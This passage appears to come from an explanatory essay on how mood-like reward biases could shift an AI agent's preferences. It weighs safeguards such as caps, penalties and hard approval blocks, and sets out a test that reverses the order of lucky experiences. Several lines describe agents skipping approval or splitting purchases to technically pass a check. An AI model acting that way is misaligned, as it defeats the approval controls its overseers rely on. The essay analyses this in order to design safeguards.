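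### What safeguards would cost

An engineer can replace the mood bias with a running average that the agent subtracts from each reward. This lowers the rewards for ordering and not ordering by the same amount, so the penalty of 11 still outweighs the gain of 10. But the agent loses the faster learning that a mood signal provides when many rewards improve together. A windfall also makes the next supplier look worse, and in tasks that end, subtraction can change which policy is best. A slower average reduces the effect of windfalls, but with a learning rate of 0.001, the average takes about 700 steps to reflect half of a lasting change.

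Capping the mood bias keeps some of its benefit. If f stays below 1.1, no mood can make a gain of 10 look larger than 11. Keeping mood from erasing a 10% difference between two suppliers requires a stricter cap of about 1.05, because the agent might meet one in its best mood and the other in its worst. But in the orchard example, the mood bonus had reached about 3.5 fruits by the tenth tree. With f capped at 1.1, the bonus for a tree that yields 14 fruits could not exceed 1.4, so the animal would learn about the good season more slowly.

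The company could instead leave f at 1.2 and raise the penalty above 12, the most that a gain of 10 can appear to be worth. This takes little effort, but someone has to know the largest possible gain in advance. A very large penalty also discourages the agent from skipping approval in an emergency, when skipping it might be right.

Giving an agent a separate mood signal for each activity would keep its luck at cards from affecting its decisions about paper. But someone has to decide where one activity ends and another begins, and a boundary in the wrong place hides real connections. If each of ten suppliers had its own signal, a fall in the price of wood pulp would have to show up in each signal separately. Separate signals also wouldn't stop a paper supplier's gift from influencing the agent's decisions about paper, because the gift is part of the same activity.

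The strongest way to protect a rule is to keep it out of the reward. A program that blocks every unapproved order works the same way whatever the agent's mood, because the agent has nothing to weigh the rule against. A written instruction is weaker, as GPT-5 mini's behaviour under pressure shows. A firm block, however, also stops the rare order that a manager would have wanted. An agent that greatly overvalues an order may still look for a way to technically pass the check, such as splitting a large purchase into small ones that don't need approval.

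### Reversing the order of experiences

An engineer can test for mood effects by giving two identical copies of an agent the same experiences in a different order and comparing what they prefer afterwards. This test doesn't require finding a mood signal inside the agent.

In the simplest version, one copy meets supplier A first and the other meets B first. Most learners give more weight to recent outcomes, so the two copies could end up with different preferences even without moods. Eldar and Niv faced a similar problem, because people might favour slot machines they had played recently. They put questionnaires between the games to reduce this effect and compared people who had won at the wheel with people who had lost.

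The engineer can do something similar by keeping the suppliers in the same order and swapping only the luck:

- Copy 1 wins at cards, deals with A, loses at cards, then deals with B.
- Copy 2 loses at cards, deals with A, wins at cards, then deals with B.

Both copies receive the same orders and the same card results in total, and both meet B last. Suppose copy 1 later chooses B 52% of the time and copy 2 chooses it 60% of the time. Recency may explain why both choose B more than half the time, but not the gap of eight percentage points between them. If the agent has an adjustable mood bias, the gap should disappear when the engineer sets f to 1.

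This shows that luck has changed the agent's preferences, but not that it has changed the agent's goals. To find out, the engineer can let both copies choose whether to order without approval, then show them accurate records of what each order was worth and let them choose again. If the difference between the copies disappears after they see the records, it looks like a competence error, but if it remains, that is better evidence that their goals now differ.

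The test's main drawback is the number of runs it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 52% and 60%, the engineer needs about 600 choices from each version. Ideally these come from many fresh copies, because a single copy's choices all depend on the same learned values. The sequence also has to be long enough for a mood to build up, since an hour-long test could miss a signal that takes weeks to change.
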